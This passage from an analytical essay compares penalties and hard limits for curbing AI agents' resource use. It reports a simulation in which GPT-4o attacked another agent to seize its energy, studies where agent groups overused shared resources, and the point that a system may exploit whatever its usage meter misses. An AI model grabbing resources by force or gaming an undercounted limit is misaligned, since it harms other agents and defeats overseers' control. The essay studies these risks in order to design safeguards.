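The evidence on agents that gather resources is thinner and comes mostly from simulations. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulated world where their energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked the other agent to take its energy in 83 per cent of trials, but in only 17 per cent when the instructions described the situation as a game. Four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked. The published averages fit six trials per condition, which would mean GPT-4o attacked five times in the first condition and once in the second. The results show that wording can matter a lot, but there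 were too few trials to estimate how often agents attack, and all of the models are now old.

Groups of agents can overuse a shared resource without attacking anyone. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes agents that drew so heavily on a shared energy supply that they defeated their own aims. It also cites GovSim, a 2024 study in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. An enforced cap could prevent this kind of overuse, which also occurs when fishing fleets share one ground.

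*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that agents can also make the opposite error and keep using too little of a resource after it has grown, even when they share evidence of the growth. A tight cap would make no difference to such a group, and a charge would make the underuse worse. None of these experiments measured how agents respond when a designer raises a charge or loosens a cap, so they provide little evidence about which instrument would have worked better.

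### How a designer differs from a government

A government has to accept a company's interests as given, but a designer can try to change an AI system's goals. In the electricity example, the designer could stop awarding points once the system had finished the jobs that people needed. Extra electricity would then earn the system no more points, and the choice between a penalty and a limit would hardly matter, as with the satiable goals in the fourth section.

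The designer can also try several penalties before using the system and estimate v directly from its responses, provided that the tests resemble the conditions the system will meet later. Nabi and colleagues ran their agents 5,835 times, whereas a regulator cannot repeat SpaceX's decisions under different launch fees.

Training a model to ration its budget in one task doesn't always carry over to another. After Wang and Xu trained an open model to ration its budget in the ball game, the share of its choices made at first sight fell from 74 to 6 per cent, but the model rationed no better than before when it had to write tools.

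The system may also mismeasure the quantity it is supposed to limit. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the problem, because a designer who writes the cost function badly will still get an unsafe system. Suppose the electricity count misses half of what the system uses, perhaps because it leaves out rented servers. Under the limit of 20 units, the system actually uses 40. Under the 80-point penalty, each unit actually used carries a penalty of only 40 points, so the system uses 60.

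An undercount does less damage under the limit here because the system responds strongly to the penalty. Its elasticity of demand at 20 units is 4, so a 1 per cent undercount increases its use by about 4 per cent under the penalty, by lowering the effective rate, but by only about 1 per cent under the limit. With an elasticity below 1, as in some published estimates for computing, a small undercount would do less damage under the penalty. Either way, a system that gains from using more has an incentive to favour whatever the count leaves out, so the count should come from a meter that the system can't influence.
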